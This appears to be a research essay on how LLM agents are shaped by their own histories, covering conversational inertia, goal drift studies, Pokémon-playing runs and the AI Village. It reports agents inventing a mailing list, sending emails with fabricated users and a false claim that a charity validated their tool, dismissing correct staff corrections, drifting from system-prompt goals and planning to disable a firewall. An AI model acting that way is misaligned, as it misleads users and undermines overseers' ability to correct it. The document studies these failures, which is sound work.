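The WebShop agent could have gotten stuck in its search loop without a false belief, because an agent's history contains its actions as well as its claims, and a model can copy an old action as readily as an old number. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies "conversational inertia."

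### Old replies as examples

According to the in-context-learning explanation, a model treats its earlier replies as examples to follow, even though nobody has checked whether they were good.

Wan and colleagues looked for signs of this copying in the model's attention, which gives each earlier token a weight as the model produces the next one. Tokens in a new reply gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, so the weights form diagonal lines when the new reply is plotted against the old ones. As the history grew, more attention went to the model's earlier replies and less to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The share going to user messages, which reported the results of the agent's actions, stayed about the same.

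The researchers don't claim to have proved that this pattern causes failures. Some of it would probably appear even if the agent chose each action independently of its earlier ones, because its replies follow a fixed format.

A maze experiment gives more direct evidence of copying. The agent always started from the same square, but its history contained either four sensible moves or a useless loop (right, left, right, left). It then had 60 steps to reach the goal. When the history contained the loop and the agent could see only the last six rounds, it succeeded in 2 of 64 attempts (3.1%). The planted moves soon dropped out of its context, but by then the agent had presumably added similar moves of its own.

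The success rate rose to 32.8%, or 21 successful attempts, when the software instead let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. The agent saw about as much history on average as before, but after a cut it had only one earlier move to look at, and so no pattern to copy.

### Training pairs from long and short histories

Wan and colleagues compared these ways of handling history in eight environments: the maze, simulated housework, online shopping, a crafting game, Hangman, and three grid puzzles. The table gives average scores out of 100. Qwen3-8B ran with thinking switched off.

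| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Cut from 12 rounds to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, after training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

To create the training data, the researchers had the model choose two actions at the same point in a task, one after reading the full history and one after reading only the recent rounds. More of the model's attention follows the diagonal pattern when it reads the full history, so they treated the short-history action as better and trained the model to prefer it. They discarded pairs in which the two actions were identical.

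While collecting the pairs, the researchers always carried out the long-history action, which led the agent into the kinds of loops it needed to learn to leave. They collected 1,000 pairs per environment and needed no rewards or correct answers, because they used the length of the history to choose which action to mark as better. In some pairs, the action marked as better must actually be worse, since the older history sometimes contains a fact the agent needs.

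Training reduced Qwen's diagonal attention by more than 10% and raised its average score by 2.5–4.6 points, but it barely helped Llama. Wan and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker inertia. In the crafting game, Llama repeated its last action 6% of the time and Qwen 28%. But seeing their full histories hurt both models about equally, so something other than repetition must also have been hurting Llama, and long-context degradation is an obvious candidate.

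### Repetition caused by forgetting

Clearing the history can also make an agent repeat itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls to solve, and counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the software summarized older steps.

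To find out why, the researchers copied 300 histories and deleted the record of the most recent call from each copy. The agent immediately repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when it was missing. Dropping old history also lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate on these tasks from 31.7% to 18.0%, but the model did better with less history in the maze and the other seven environments.

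The tasks differ in how much the agent has to remember. Each message in the maze gives the agent's current position and the goal, so it can choose a sensible move without knowing how it got there. In one CodeGym task, the agent must count clusters of servers on a grid and keep track of those it has visited. The simulated household tasks include both kinds of problem. When Wan and colleagues ran 50 of them 16 times under each of two rules for forgetting, the success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points on a fifth of the tasks. In one case, the agent decided that its task was impossible and kept issuing the command "exit" until the software cut its history.

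Loops are associated with failure, though hard tasks may cause both. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its CodeGym runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a puzzle box, and success was also lower where loops were more common.

Stopping the loops doesn't necessarily make an agent succeed more often. Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid its own repeated calls and prefer the action that had eventually broken the loop. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than five, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same method raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%.

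### A fund manager with two possible goals

Copying old moves wastes time in a maze, and in a task with competing goals it can also keep an agent working towards the wrong one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in its system prompt, was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The profitable stocks were all in heavy polluters and the clean ones earned little, so every purchase served one goal at the expense of the other.

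At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and a budget. News articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. For example, if the agent's goal was to cut emissions, a pension fund might complain about poor returns. Once the agent gave in, further articles praised its new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure and measured two kinds of drift:

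- drift through actions = share of the available money put into the right stocks without pressure − the same share in the test run
- drift through inaction = share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks in the test run − the same share without pressure

If an agent put 80% of its money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% in the test, its drift through actions was 0.2. If the share was higher in the test, the drift counted as zero.

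The wording of the goal strongly affected drift. When the system prompt was just a request for profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both drifted by more than 0.9. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions nearly eliminated drift under pressure.

In a harder version, the agent pursued profit first, for between 2 and 64 quarters. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice this for itself, return to its main goal of cutting emissions, and sell its polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent, showed no drift through actions in any of 240 runs, the longest of which exceeded 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues call this nearly perfect adherence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reliably sell the polluting stocks it already held. Its drift through inaction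 was 0.72 after 64 quarters of seeking profit, when emails and news urged it to continue.

### Why a longer history brought more drift

The agent generally drifted more when it had spent more quarters seeking profit. Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift by changing what the agent could read when it was time to switch.

The researchers replaced the profit-seeking history with a single token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower than with the real history, so length alone explained little. In another test, they emptied the agent's context but kept its portfolio and system prompt. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the earlier phase, so the cause was the agent's ability to read its past behaviour rather than a more complicated portfolio.

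To test for imitation, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with a nonsense sentence. An agent that copied this sentence couldn't trade, so it would get the highest drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be higher in models that had drifted more in the original test. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The test also shows agents imitating useless replies, which isn't the same as taking up a different goal.

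Imitation would explain why agents with the emphatic prompt were so much better at resisting pressure than at switching goals. An agent that begins by buying the right stocks can ignore the emails by repeating what it did last quarter. When it is supposed to switch goals, the same habit keeps it holding, or even buying, the wrong stocks. Steady behaviour under pressure is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing its goal, because an agent that only copied itself would look equally steady. To tell the two apart, a test has to include a point where the goal requires the agent to do something new.

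### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Newer models do much better on the original test than the models in that study did. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models stuck to the goal of maximizing profit, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

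The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o-mini run in which the agent had already abandoned profit for clean energy. Each model continued the run for ten quarters under the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted all the pressure in their own runs, generally moved even further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Because all the models continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, the results may partly reflect peculiarities of that run.

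The new drift score was close to the share of money in the wrong stocks. An agent that inherited a bad portfolio and made only good purchases would therefore still show drift until it sold the old stocks. In a version with a planned switch from cutting emissions to making profit, many models made only good purchases but didn't sell the old stocks. In one run, even without an inherited history, Qwen3-235B said that profit was now its only objective and called two old holdings "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions covered existing investments.

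In another experiment, the models continued from their own histories. Each model spent 15 quarters maximizing profit, and the researchers then edited the system prompt to call for minimal emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit through the final quarter, the 25th. The thinking version of Claude usually switched to the new goal. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks. The GPT and Gemini models also switched reliably.

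A general tendency to obey the system prompt doesn't explain which models resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini did, yet Gemini was much better at adopting the edited goal.

Inherited drift also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent sorted an emergency-room queue and had to put insured patients first, while messages urged it to prioritize medical need. After taking over, under this pressure, a history that had already drifted from the goal, every model but Qwen3-235B largely recovered. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. The agent also has less to undo, since patients leave the queue but stocks stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them.

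### A changed aim or a habit

Psychologists test whether an animal is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the rat should then stop pressing unless it is acting out of habit. Rats tend to stop after moderate training but continue after extensive training.

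Editing the system prompt is a similar test because it changes which actions are worth taking but leaves the record of past behaviour in place. The models that kept seeking profit acted like the extensively trained rats. They also drifted more after a longer profit-seeking phase, which fits the comparison. But the agent's habit depends on text that developers can delete, unlike a rat's, which comes from lasting changes in its brain.

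An agent that has adopted a new aim should find new ways to pursue it, and some drifted agents do. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B ranked the current stocks by emissions and recommended the cleanest, although its instructions called for profit. The available stocks changed from quarter to quarter, so it was doing more than repeating earlier purchases. However, GPT-4o-mini's history contained statements about sustainability as well as trades, and a model that continues such a record can continue the aim along with the actions. Clearing the context can't show whether an agent has adopted a new aim or is only continuing the record, because an aim picked up from the history would disappear along with the habit.

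Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found a clear exception to agents' tendency to keep acting as they did at the start. They gave programming agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule, such as to save time by not rechecking users' login tokens, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini obeyed the login rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every run. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

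Copying can't explain why GPT-5 mini abandoned a rule it had been following, or why it drifted mainly towards security. Saebo and colleagues suggest that training made the models favour some values over others, and that repeated arguments gradually exposed this preference. Copying may still have helped the violations continue once they had begun. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy, so not every model leaned towards the safer choice.

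The agents that bought the right new stocks but kept the old ones don't fit either explanation neatly. If their goal had changed, their purchases should have changed too. They may have had a habit of holding stocks, but they may also have misunderstood the budget. After a takeover, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the budget included earlier investments.

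Changing only the instruction while keeping the situation fixed directly measures how much a goal affects an agent's actions. *DeRail* (2026) applies this test to robot controllers, which sometimes finish putting away a bowl after receiving a new instruction to turn on a stove. In the most extreme case, a controller's predicted movements were nearly the same under four different instructions. The robot's current position seems to lead the controller to continue the old task, even without a written history.

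For the trading agents, a closer equivalent of the rat experiment would begin after an agent had drifted towards clean energy. The experimenters could then make the company behind its favourite clean stock a heavy polluter. An agent that now aimed to cut emissions would sell the stock, while one that was repeating its earlier purchases would buy more. But an agent with that aim might also buy more if it overlooked the new emissions figure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that failure can come from limited ability, and therefore also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activity.

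## False notes in two long public runs

Developers can weaken an agent's tendency to copy its history by clearing the context. In runs that last for weeks, the harness clears it repeatedly, but the agent carries on from summaries and notes, which can also be wrong. Two public runs have lasted long enough to show how this happens. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue for hundreds of hours. In the other, the AI Village, agents based on many models have kept written memories since April 2025.

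### A guard who wanted a drink

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report by Google's Gemini Team, describes two Pokémon runs. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started streaming the first in March 2025 and changed the harness as problems came up. The model finished the game after 813 hours. The second run used the same harness throughout and took 406.5 hours.

Zhang's harness gave the model a screenshot and information read directly from the running game. The model's actions stayed in its context for 100 turns, and then a summary replaced them. Every 1,000 turns, the system compressed the accumulated summaries again. The model also kept a list of three main goals and others for things like exploration and backup plans. Every 25 turns, another copy of the model, Guidance Gemini, read the same context and tried to point out mistakes.

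In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In two later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The Gemini Team traces the mistake to what the model had learned in training about other Pokémon games, and says the goal list and Guidance Gemini could both cause such fixations. The report doesn't trace the belief about the TEA message by message, but the harness suggests how it could last. Once "find the TEA" is on the goal list, the model rereads it as it plays. After 100 turns the details of a failed search are gone, and the summary may record only that the TEA is still missing. A failed search also doesn't refute the belief, because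 the player could have looked in the wrong places. Guidance Gemini was a poor safeguard because it read the same goals and summaries and had learned the same things in training.

The team uses "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game has entered many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. Removing that information could take a very long time, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. It once planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would then move. Context poisoning could also lead to what the team calls the "black-out" strategy, in which the model let all its Pokémon faint instead of trying to walk out of a place. This sent it back to the nearest Pokémon Center and cost it half its money.

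The TEA is weaker evidence of context poisoning than it first appears, because the belief came from training and the model could have produced it again from an empty context. Zhang's remedy also dealt with the source of the belief rather than with the model's notes. In the second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. The model avoided several confusions with other games, though it may also have lost useful knowledge at a few important points. The prompt alone can't explain the shorter playing time, because the second run also had a finished harness from the start and a newer version of the model.

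The team also noticed that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. This resembles the copying that Wan and colleagues measured, but the team calls its own observation anecdotal.

A record of failures could also be useful. On one road, the model got stuck on a square it couldn't leave because the harness pressed the buttons too slowly. It spent four hours trying to walk out, dig out and use an escape rope. Then it thought of flying to another town, which worked. Each failure had ruled out one way of escaping, whereas a failure in the search for the TEA ruled out only one more place to look.

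### Written mistakes against the screen

In *Research Notes*, an anonymous experimenter compared three models playing Pokémon Red with nearly the same harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 kept relying on mistakes in their history or map even when the screen plainly contradicted them. In one case, o3 misjudged the position of three balls in a laboratory by two squares and didn't correct the mistake for hundreds of actions. It was especially good at keeping track of its context, which made the mistake harder to correct. Claude 3.7 made similar mistakes but was more likely to notice that its earlier statements were nonsense.

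None of the models could see the screen well, so relying on text was often sensible. They didn't trust all text equally, though. When the harness correctly displayed which town they were in, they sometimes argued that it must be wrong, until the prompt included a warning that the information came straight from the game.

The experimenter's harness let the models write their own labels on the map. If a model labelled a bare patch of ground as an entrance, it could waste hundreds of actions there. Zhang's harness avoided this problem by filling in the map from the game's data. As in Serval's counting experiment, a program with access to the right answer kept that part of the record correct.

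False notes also caused trouble for Claude, in a separate public run by an Anthropic employee. Claude marked a house as "explored" without having looked at the back half, then took days to find the exit there. During another attempt, it made all its Pokémon faint to get out of a cave, as Gemini did. It then deleted its correct notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had made it through, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*.

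The experimenter also added a second copy of the model to give hints whenever the first seemed stuck. The hints helped more than they hurt, but the second copy occasionally repeated a false claim from the conversation.

In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes a race between a newer model and an older one in another game of the series. Gemini 3 Pro earned all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden boss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*. This was a single race, and we can't tell from it whether the newer model kept better notes or simply played better.

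In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, taking about 112,000 steps (*hurtling through 2026*, 2026). *On getting unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, and partly to new tools, such as one for saving screenshots. But a comment on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* says the harness had also lost some aids, including a critic that used to help Claude when it got stuck. The commenter notes that nobody knows for certain how older models would do in the new harness.

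Comparing Gemini with Claude is harder still because different developers built their harnesses and Zhang was changing his during the first run, as *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out. Later in 2026, though, Claude Fable finished FireRed in just over 50 hours without needing elaborate aids, using only images of the screen, according to an update under *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*.

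### A contact list that never existed

Agents in the AI Village do more varied work than agents playing a video game. AI Digest, the charity that runs the village, gives each agent a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. The agents usually get a new goal each week, such as organizing an event or running an online shop.

Binksmith describes the agents' memory in *How the AI Village works*. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts an agent to write down everything worth remembering. It adds this note to the agent's memory and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the memory but not the full history behind it. When the memory gets too long, the agent condenses it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

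Repeatedly summarizing an agent's memory can remove the evidence for a claim but keep the claim. Kozobarich observes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents often catch a mistake within a session by checking their log of actions. Several summaries later, the memory may record only that the agent "verified before reporting," without what it checked or how sure it was. One agent, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

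The full chat transcripts still exist, and an agent can ask another model to search them. But Kozobarich finds that this record hasn't become part of the agents' practical memory. The agents also write themselves guides and lessons that they later fail to read.

In 2025, four agents were organizing a party in San Francisco for a story they had written when one of them, o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 then told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the missing contacts, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

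Eventually Claude Opus 4 "rebuilt" the list from its mailbox, and the result included the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet added three addresses of event venues to its own version, and o3 added some local media outlets. Because the false claim had led the agents to create real files, an agent looking for evidence of a list would now find some.

The agents finally accepted that there was no list, and 23 people came to the party. They had also lost track of some real artwork. Gemini 2.5 Pro had made better pictures for the story than the ones they used, but it failed to share most of them and then forgot about them. AI Digest doesn't know why some information lasts in the agents' memories and some disappears.

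Kozobarich reports that on another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist and took the staff's correction for gaslighting. Their logs showed only that they had searched for it. Later, an agent wrote in a history of the Village that during this incident agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Anyone who relied on this history would learn to distrust the staff, even though the staff had been right.

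### How misclicks became a hostile system

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village in April 2025 and often clicked in the wrong place. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* how it came to treat its own mistakes as faults in the system. Once it tried to click on a chat icon that wasn't there, opened the calculator instead, and blamed a "chat-to-calculator bug".

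Gemini gave many of its supposed bugs elaborate names and kept a list of them. It eventually described its computer as "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than the other agents' computers. A name is short enough to survive many rewrites of an agent's memory, but the details of where the agent clicked are likely to be lost. Later sessions could therefore start with a list of faults but without the evidence that would have explained them.

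The catalogue affected what Gemini did. Gemini led the other agents in a week-long session that documented 26 bugs. In a chess tournament, it reported "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew when the staff suggested it do its best with workarounds. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that it also quit a game it had been doing well at because the screen wouldn't scroll, although there was nothing to scroll to.

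Other agents also came to believe that the environment was broken. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Claude agents that usually worked steadily stopped attempting some tasks because of this belief. Their bug reports then looked like independent confirmation of Gemini's. At one point the agents agreed, wrongly, that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months.

Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside enthusiasts who describe their account as far from rigorous. They were looking for unusual behaviour, so they had little reason to report a misclick that an agent noticed and corrected. Gemini had taken more than 358,000 actions on its computer by late November 2026, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, so a few dozen striking episodes can't show how often its notes were wrong. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts, which researchers could use to count the false notes and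 see how many the agents corrected.

### Corrections from staff and from other agents

Late in 2025, the Village's director told the agents that most of their problems were their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and recorded it in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". It described its catalogue of named bugs as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

A newer agent, Gemini 3 Pro, asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. When the volunteer couldn't, the agent wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing. The new note was right about the bugs but wrong about how the agent had found out. It also left out the director's correction. Recording that he had been right might have made the agent more willing to accept his next correction.

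The staff's correction didn't last for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with supposed proof that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system. The staff had once repaired Gemini's computer and talked to it until its mood improved. This time they asked the other agents to help, as AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes.

Gemini planned to take down its computer's firewall to defeat the adversary. Two GPT models urged it to stop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the adversary was imaginary. Gemini agreed to leave the firewall alone and stop using outdated tools, and then found that everything worked. The exchange took nine minutes. Gemini's memory contained the full correction at the end of the day and a week later.

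Gemini went back to pursuing the Village's goals instead of fighting its supposed adversary, but it was no better at them than before. It still clicked in the wrong places and now blamed ordinary bugs. The correction had replaced a false conclusion but hadn't changed the behaviour that led to it, so Gemini kept running into problems that seemed to support the old belief.

By November 2026 the improvement had partly worn off. AI Digest's profile of Gemini says the agent's retraction "didn't hold for long". Twice Gemini misread a list and panicked, thinking all its code repositories had vanished. It also reported that a website's search function was "completely broken" and later admitted that its testing method was flawed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile, which comes with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The profile also says some of Gemini's difficulties with its browser and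 with entering text were real, so Gemini was sometimes right to blame its tools.

Gemini may have been more willing to listen to the other agents than to the staff, but it also saw for itself that its computer worked. Nobody ran a second copy of Gemini from the same moment without the intervention, so there is no way to separate these causes or to know how long the belief would have lasted otherwise.

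The staff have also tried to prevent the misclicks. Binksmith says the harness gives the Gemini models extra instructions, including one to look up an item's exact position before clicking. This may keep some false bug reports out of memory, but it also means the Gemini agents no longer run under quite the same conditions as the others.

### Other models with the same kind of memory

Another model in the Village, o3, had a different problem with its memory. When it lacked information, it often made up a placeholder, such as a name and password for a social media account. Tekofsky found that o3 invented data and later treated it as real far more than the other agents did, and suspected that later rewrites of its memory dropped the fact that the data was fake. If so, the first note was harmless, and the error came from shortening it.

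Losing evidence can't explain every failure, however. In a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking who qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent rejections to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 kept this claim in its memory alongside a note of the rejection it had received. Its claims grew over dozens of emails, and it eventually told people that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

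Opus's memory contained the contradiction every time it wrote an email, much as the history of the agent booking the Lisbon trip still contained the conference date. Opus also had to compare the two notes to notice the contradiction. It may have made false claims even without the false note. When the Claude agents later promoted a puzzle game, they began making up users and testimonials, mostly after five to ten emails, with no earlier false claim to copy.

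Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had false beliefs about its computer, but the seven emails it sent were all truthful.

Agents could also make the opposite of Gemini's mistake and dismiss a real fault. In a game with secret saboteurs, an agent running on Claude Code stopped working properly, and the others voted it out. The staff explained the next day that it had had a technical problem. The agents let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues", Kozobarich reports.

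AI Digest came a little closer to an experiment when it ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, while the first stayed in the Village's own harness. Binksmith noticed no major difference in competence over four months. The comparison was informal, and AI Digest didn't design it to test the effects of false notes.

### Work that continued across sessions

Memory also let agents finish projects too long for a single session. While playing Pokémon, Gemini lost to an opponent who used Water-type Pokémon, then spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon that were strong against them and won the rematch. It also kept track of long chains of tasks, such as catching a particular Pokémon to teach it a move that Gemini would need later.

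In the Village, the agents who searched for the imaginary mailing list also built a website, promoted their party and found a person to host it. In 2026, agents maintained planning documents and a budget for another San Francisco event, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. Claude Opus 4.6 also built itself an additional memory system with several layers.

Despite its false bug reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept up a writing project for months. It began a web serial in July 2026 and had passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October. It then wrote more than 4,400 poems. But files disappeared, the chapter numbering went wrong, and Gemini rewrote one poem at least 23 times. Claude Opus 4.8 published the work, corrected plot inconsistencies and caught the duplicate titles. Gemini's memory kept the project going, but Claude did much of the checking that Gemini should have been able to do from its own notes.

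## Memory built from an agent's own past runs

Experiments can show how much notes help or hurt an agent, which the AI Village and Gemini's Pokémon games can't. Researchers give an agent a long series of similar tasks, store its past runs or lessons drawn from them, and vary what goes into the memory. The model stays the same throughout, so only the agent's memory can improve or get worse.

### Searching a bank of old runs

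Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote programs to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicted the path a car should take over the next few seconds, and the third identified network attacks from traffic data. Each had a stored record of past tasks and what the agent had done on them.

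When a new task arrives, software searches the bank for the most similar past tasks. For the health-records agent, it turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It measures the similarity of two questions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It then adds the four most similar questions to the prompt as examples, along with the programs the agent wrote for them. The driving agent gets one example, and the network agent gets three. Afterwards, the new run may also go into the bank.

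Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's new output usually resembled the stored output too, a pattern they call "experience-following". They used a code-plagiarism detector to measure how similar the health-records agent's programs were. For the driving agent, they used exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two paths, so identical paths score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. As the bank grew, the software found closer matches, and the outputs became more alike.

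This correlation doesn't by itself show that the agents were copying. Similar questions often need similar programs, so an agent that ignored its examples could produce the same pattern. Changing what goes into the bank gives better evidence. All the agents began with 100 or 180 examples, and the table shows how often they succeeded under four rules for adding more.

| Runs added to the bank | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
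|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new. Storing only the runs that a language model approved helped the health-records agent a great deal, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples. The best results came from checking each run against the answer key, which stood in for a human reviewer. Few users could check an agent's work that thoroughly. Every agent in the experiment also had some examples, so the results show the value of adding to a memory bank but don't show whether having one is better than having none.

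### The same examples with the errors removed

To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test but replaced the agent's predicted path in each stored case with the correct one. The agent received the same old cases for every task as before, so any difference in its results had to come from errors in the stored paths.

The agent did better from the start with the correct paths as examples than with its own past runs. When it stored every run, or every run a language model approved, it fell further behind as the test went on. When it stored only runs close to the correct path, it started behind but caught up, and was ahead after about 2,000 tasks. Accuracy may not be the only thing that makes an example useful, as selection could also have left the agent with runs that were easier for it to imitate.

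This is error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a bad run, follows it, and may store the result as another bad example. Such a loop would produce the growing disadvantage. The disadvantage could also grow because a larger bank supplies closer matches, which the agent follows more faithfully, errors included. Stored errors can do harm even without a loop. When the researchers added random errors to a bank that received no new runs, the agent's performance fell quickly within 500 tasks. None of this is evidence of self-conditioning, because the agent was reproducing errors from similar cases.

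### Deleting unhelpful runs

The researchers also tried removing runs from the bank. One rule deleted runs that the software had rarely retrieved lately. Another deleted a run after about five uses if the agent had done poorly, on average, on the tasks where that run served as an example. With reliable checking, applying both rules to the health-records agent cut its bank from 1,012 runs to 248 and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. For the network agent, the second rule alone worked better than both together, raising accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%.

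When a language model did the judging, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge's mistakes led the rule to delete good examples. Deleting only the rarely used runs was safer. It cut that agent's memory bank from 1,083 runs to 163 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

A run can be a poor example even if the agent did everything right at the time. Some stored tasks looked similar to new ones but led to quite different outputs, and the rule based on results tended to remove them. For our booking agent, a successful flight booking to Lisbon might look like a close match when the user wants to go there by train. A run can also become a bad example if a tool changes later.

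### Lessons that lose their meaning

Complete runs take up a lot of context, so many systems have the model write general lessons and store those instead. The model revises the lessons as new runs come in, a process researchers call consolidation. ExpeL, an early method of this kind, keeps a list of rules and has the model add, edit or remove rules as it reviews past runs.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation under conditions that should have suited it. They used puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, in which a solver works out from examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, such as recolouring the largest shape. GPT-5.4 had already solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then went through them one by one, ten times over, with a correct solution each time, and updated its lessons after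 every puzzle. When it tried the same 19 puzzles with those lessons, it solved only 10.

Some of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, with or without memory. When they repeated the experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with lessons updated after every puzzle and 70.0% with lessons written from all the solutions at once. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the solutions and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth, because both tests used the same ones.

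After the ten passes, the lessons had shrunk to a single entry, although the 19 puzzles had followed six kinds of rule. The entry described how to find a large frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. A new puzzle required erasing every shape of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without the lesson and none with it. When given the lesson, it identified the right colour but treated the shape in that colour as the frame, looked for shapes inside it, and returned an empty grid.

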